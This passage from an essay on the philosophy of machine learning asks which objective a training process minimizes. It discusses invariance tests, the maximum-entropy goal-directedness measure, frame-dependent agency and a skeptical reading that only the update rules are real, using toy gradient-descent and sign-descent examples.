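Woodward's idea of invariance across background conditions connects the two tests. The Brains Blog's *Woodward on Invariance across Background Conditions* introduces it with a woman who is illiterate because her racist society denies education to people with dark skin. Her genes for dark skin make a difference to whether she can read, but in a less racist society they wouldn't. If editing the loss changed the outcome of training under only one seed or step size, the link between loss and outcome would be similarly fragile. So the most informative experiment would compare training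 on the original and edited losses under many conditions.

Interventions can also test implicit regularizers. For example, we can try to cancel the finite-step penalty, (η/4)‖∇L‖², by subtracting it from the loss in the code. In the toy problem with a step size of 0.1, this raises the factor by which each step multiplies the error from 0.5 to 0.625, close to gradient flow's 0.607. This supports the claim that the penalty accounts for most of the difference between gradient descent and gradient flow.

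### Predicting training as the pursuit of a goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behavior. On this view, the objective of training is whichever goal best helps us predict what training does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) builds on this idea with maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), a measure of how well a proposed utility function predicts a system's choices.

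They illustrate it with a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and goes toward it 80% of the time. The proposed utility function is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. A perfect optimizer would always get the cheese, but a system can have a goal without being good at pursuing it. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of competence. For each level, they assume that the mouse is as random as it could be while still doing that well. In a single decision, this means that the probability of a choice is proportional to

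e^(β × expected utility)

where β is zero for a mouse that chooses at random and grows with competence. They pick the β that best predicts the mouse's actual choices and compare this prediction with random guessing. The average log-probability of the mouse's choice is −0.50 under the best prediction and −0.69 under random guessing, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always went toward the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum.

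A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because its behavior is just as predictable. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such behavior a negative score instead. Without this change, the measure can't distinguish training that minimizes L from training that minimizes −L, although weak descent easily can.

Minibatch noise affects the score much as it affected Lee and McShea's measure of persistence. In the one-parameter model with correct answers 0 and 2, we can treat each step as a choice between up and down, with lower loss as the utility. With one example per minibatch, the first step scores 0.69 from θ = 3 but zero from θ = 1.5, where up and down are equally likely. Training from θ = 1.5 still moves toward 1 on average because the steps down are larger than the steps up, but our variable records only their direction.

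MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the score depends heavily on which variables we include and which situations the system happens to encounter. They suggest that interventions might separate true goals, which continue to predict behavior when conditions change, from spurious ones, which predict it only in some circumstances. That would make robustness part of the interpretive account.

One of their experiments closely parallels our two-optimizer case. An agent in a small grid had to reach a goal region while avoiding a cliff. When they widened the region from one square to four, the optimal agent's score for the actual reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9. More behaviors succeed with a wider target, so success is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to succeed. When they let an algorithm search for the utility function that best predicted the agent's behavior, the score stayed between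 32 and 36. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted this better than the actual reward did.

The line of zero-loss solutions is like the wide goal region. From "lower the loss", we can predict that each optimizer will reach the line, but not where. To predict the exact endpoint, we have to add "and stay as close to the start as possible" for gradient descent and "and keep the largest change small" for sign descent. An interpretive account therefore tends to give the two optimizers different objectives. This agrees with the counterfactual test under endpoint selection, but not under weak descent, where the same loss passes the test for both optimizers.

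Adding more and more detail to improve the prediction would eventually give us the goal "go to the point where this run ends", which is the moving bowl from earlier. MacDermott and colleagues have a similar problem, because any system that behaves deterministically gets the highest possible score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. They avoid this by measuring goals only over other variables, such as positions in the grid, and mention penalizing complicated utility functions as an alternative.

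*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) proposes a measure that doesn't assume a particular goal. One version divides the probability of a behavior if it came from optimizing a randomly drawn reward function by its probability if the behavior itself were drawn at random. A high ratio would suggest that training has some goal, but it wouldn't help us choose between the loss and a regularizer.

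### Does the answer depend on a frame of reference?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that we can't determine whether a system is an agent until we make four choices, which they collectively call a reference frame. We have to choose a boundary between the system and its surroundings, a set of variables for deciding whether the system causes its own actions, a principle for what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal, and a standard for which changes in behavior count as adapting.

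Abel and colleagues give the example of a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°. We could say that its goal is a temperature of 20°, and that a rock's goal is to roll downhill. We need a further principle, such as Dennett's appeal to usefulness, to dismiss these goals as meaningless. Abel and colleagues think the choice of principle is arbitrary, and they leave open how to choose a good frame.

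Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. In their view, a score like MEG shows only how well a model fits a system. They ask whether a mouse wants cheese, this particular piece of cheese, or cheese right now, since the same behavior can fit all three. Similarly, everything gradient descent does in the toy problem fits both "reach zero loss" and "reach zero loss near the start".

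Rajcic and Søgaard also tested whether goals can be read from a system's internals. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from the weights which task a network had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance, which they acknowledge may be partly due to their choice of classifier. This experiment was on trained networks. For a training process, we can read the loss in the code, but we still have to decide whether to count the preferences that the optimizer adds.

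The range of conditions in the counterfactual test looks like part of a frame too. Millikan makes a similar point about a washing machine in *Biofunctions*. The machine is disposed to clean clothes, but also to rattle the dishes and warm the room, and what it does depends on the voltage, the floor and what people put in it. Nothing in the machine determines which of these effects we should explain or which conditions we should allow. Similarly, we have to decide whether the training process includes the step size, which conditions to vary, and what "descend" means.

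A defender of the counterfactual test can accept all this and still deny that it makes the answer subjective. A train's speed depends on the frame of reference, but everyone who measures it correctly in the same frame gets the same result. Likewise, once we specify the conditions and the meaning of "descend", whether a function passes the test is a fact about the algorithm.

Choices of range are also easier to reconcile than choices of frame in general. If a candidate must decrease in every run, one that fails on some set of conditions also fails on any larger set that includes them. For example, −θ₁ failed with just two starting points, and adding more conditions can't change that. So two researchers who disagree about the range can combine their sets of conditions and see which candidates still pass.

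We think this reply works well for rejecting candidates, but less well for choosing the objective. If one researcher includes step sizes at which training diverges, combining the sets can leave no candidate. If we instead count the proportion of successful runs, we again have to decide how to weight the conditions. And a larger range doesn't help us decide whether to ask about weak descent or endpoint selection, although the answers differ for our two optimizers.

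Rajcic and Søgaard are themselves open to the practical reply that measures of goal-directedness are useful even if none is objective. They ask researchers to state their assumptions clearly and use the measures only in suitable settings.

### The update rule as the whole truth

A skeptic could say that no fact settles which objective a training process is minimizing. Gradient descent subtracts a multiple of the gradient, and sign descent subtracts a multiple of the gradient's signs. Each rule, together with the starting point, data, settings and seed, determines every step of a run, so on this view "objective" is only convenient shorthand.

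This view is stronger for training than for people or animals. As Rajcic and Søgaard explain, Dennett meant his approach for systems that are too complex to explain through their physics or design, but we can write gradient descent on one line. The skeptic can also explain why the disagreement about our two optimizers is hard to settle. Everyone agrees about both rules and both endpoints, so it may only be about how to use a word.

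The update rules explain why gradient descent ends at (0.2, 0.4) and sign descent ends at (⅓, ⅓), but not why both endpoints satisfy θ₁ + 2θ₂ = 1. If r is the error, the loss falls at a rate of 5r² under gradient flow and 3|r| under the continuous version of sign descent, so in both cases it keeps falling until r is zero, which is true only on that line. The same reasoning applies to coordinate descent, which uses a third rule and ends at (0, 0.5).

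We would also lose predictions that don't require following a run, such as those of the maximum-margin theorem and the central flow.

The skeptic can reply that these results all follow from the update rules, so we can accept them without believing in objectives. We agree that they add no further facts about how training behaves. But to obtain them, researchers had to find a function that decreases or a quantity that the endpoint optimizes, and then work out the conditions under which this holds. The counterfactual test requires the same work, whether or not we call the result an objective.

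Without an origin-based account, we would also lose the distinction between a mistaken update rule and one that is merely different. The mistyped plus sign is a mistake only because the programmer intended another rule. That intention is a fact about the code's history, and we can't recover it from the update rule or how the code runs. This is the strongest reason to keep an origin-based account alongside the others.
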